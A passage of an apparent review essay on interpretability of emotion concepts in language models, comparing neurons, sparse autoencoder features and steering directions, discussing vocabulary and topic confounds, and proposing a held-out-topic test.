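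| Texts | No steering | Emotion vectors | Sparse features |
|---|---|---|---|
| The datasets used for training | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.70 |
| EmoEvent, a separate dataset | 0.41 | 0.48 | 0.46 |

Sparse features did better than emotion vectors on the familiar datasets but slightly worse on EmoEvent, where emotion vectors scored higher in five of the seven models. One explanation is that the learned multipliers partly adapted to the original texts. Better emotion recognition doesn't mean that a method better separates emotion concepts from their correlates, because correlates also help a model choose the right label.

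The paper does control for vocabulary. The researchers found the single words and word pairs most closely tied to each label, removed every text that contained one, and balanced the labels. Without any new training, steering still raised the score from 0.54 to 0.65, so the most obvious words can't explain the gain. But the filter leaves less obvious vocabulary in place and doesn't control for topic. Topic matters because the texts include ISEAR and crowd-enVENT, where Wegge and Klinger found links between topics and emotions. The experiment also tests only the effect of steering, not whether a given feature responds to anger without angry words.

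### Taking jealousy apart

Shou and Guan ask which parts of a situation produce an emotion, rather than treating the emotion as a single thing with correlates. They study jealousy of someone more successful and single out two factors from the psychological literature: superiority (the other person does better) and relevance (the area in which they do better matters to one's own identity). For example, a pianist may envy another pianist's prize but not a swimmer's.

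Gemini 3 Pro wrote 200 pairs of short scenarios for jealousy and 200 for each of its ingredients. Both scenarios in a pair had to have the same area of life, relationship between the people and sentence structure. The researchers subtracted averages to get a direction for each ingredient, then removed the overlap between the directions so that superiority would not include relevance. As a placebo, they also made a direction for the day of the week, Tuesday or Thursday, because finding that weekdays contribute to jealousy would have revealed a flaw in the method.

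They report that eight Llama, Qwen and Gemma models represent jealousy as a linear combination of superiority and relevance, with superiority as the trigger and relevance as a multiplier of jealousy's intensity. These two descriptions are not quite consistent. In a linear combination, $J = aS + bR$, relevance adds the same amount of jealousy whether or not anyone else is doing better. If relevance is a multiplier, the formula needs a product, as in $J = aS + cSR$, and relevance has no effect without a superior rival. Scenarios in which a subject matters a great deal to someone but nobody else does better at it would distinguish the two.

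The matched pairs control for topic, relationship and syntax, which is more than most emotion studies do. The placebo uses weekdays, which have no connection with jealousy in ordinary text, so a correlate such as disappointment would be a harder test. In the high-superiority scenarios, the main character does badly while a peer excels, so the direction for superiority may also represent the character's failure. Scenarios in which both characters fail could help separate the two.

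### The case for neurons

Shu and colleagues object to using neurons as the unit because they are polysemantic and because changing them can have unintended effects. Changing neurons doesn't always have such effects. In the speech study by Zhao and colleagues, zeroing the neurons for one emotion had little effect on the other emotions. The researchers zeroed sets of neurons rather than single ones, but they needed no sparse autoencoder to find them.

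A feed-forward layer also applies its function $f$ to each neuron separately, so mixing the neurons' inputs into new combinations before applying $f$ would change what the layer computes. By contrast, one could rotate the axes of the residual stream and adjust the weights around it without changing what the model does, apart from details of the rescaling step. Applying $f$ to each neuron separately may therefore lead training to line up some concepts with individual neurons, but not necessarily anger.

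Single neurons have considerable practical advantages as a unit of analysis. They are already part of the model, so they require no extra training and no choice of dictionary, and two research groups that study neuron 7,000 in layer 12 are studying the same thing. Two sparse autoencoders trained on the same model can learn different features. An autoencoder also reconstructs activations imperfectly, so its features may miss part of what the model uses, whereas the neurons' contributions add up exactly to the layer's output.

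Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 neurons for verb agreement, which is another point in favour of neurons. If concepts were always spread thinly over a layer, that number should have been much larger. Grammar may depend on unusually few neurons, though, and nobody has yet shown the same for anger. A circuit of 200 neurons for anger would still not be a single anger neuron. The natural unit would be the small set, and one could measure each neuron's contribution to it.

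### Why a different unit keeps the same confound

Suppose a model represents anger and angry words separately, along directions $a$ and $w$ of length 1 at right angles to each other. A researcher collects texts in which 90% of the angry ones and 10% of the others contain an angry word. Subtracting the averages gives

$$v = a + (0.9 - 0.1)\,w = a + 0.8\,w$$

An angry text with no angry words has a projection of 1 on $v$, while a calm text that contains an angry word, for example as a crossword answer, has a projection of 0.8. The model represented the word and the emotion separately, but the researcher's texts confounded them. If half the texts in each group had contained an angry word, the $w$ terms would have cancelled and $v$ would have equalled $a$.

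Sparse autoencoders can also mix anger ($a$) with angry words ($w$). To rebuild $a + w$, two separate features each need an activation of 1, so the sparsity penalty is proportional to 2. A single feature in the direction $(a + w)/\sqrt{2}$ needs an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, or about 1.41. When anger and angry words nearly always occur together, training therefore favours one merged feature over two separate ones. A penalty on the number of active features also favours merging. A larger dictionary has more room for features that cover anger without the words, and Shu and colleagues likewise suggest that wider autoencoders may capture finer concepts.

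One advantage of directions over neurons is that researchers can correct them. They can balance the texts, average over several kinds of material, or project out a known correlate, as Shou and Guan did with overlapping ingredients. A neuron's weights are fixed, so a researcher can only accept the neuron or look for a better one. But because directions can be corrected, researchers can also more easily adjust them until they get the result they expected.

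The best current evidence that a representation separates an emotion from its vocabulary comes from tests of directions, especially the dose test. But researchers have tested directions more strictly than the other units, and no published study seems to have tried all three units on the same matched texts, so this evidence doesn't show that directions separate the two better than neurons do.

Keeman's matched pairs for rage, which cover six topics, would allow a first comparison of neurons, sparse features and directions in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The researcher would use the pairs from five topics to choose the best neuron and the best sparse feature and to compute an averaged direction, then count how often each is more active on the rage version in the sixth topic. They would repeat this with each topic held out in turn. The test must use an unseen topic because the layer has 14,336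 neurons and perhaps 32,768 features to choose from but only one averaged direction, and the best of many candidates always looks good on the texts used to choose it.
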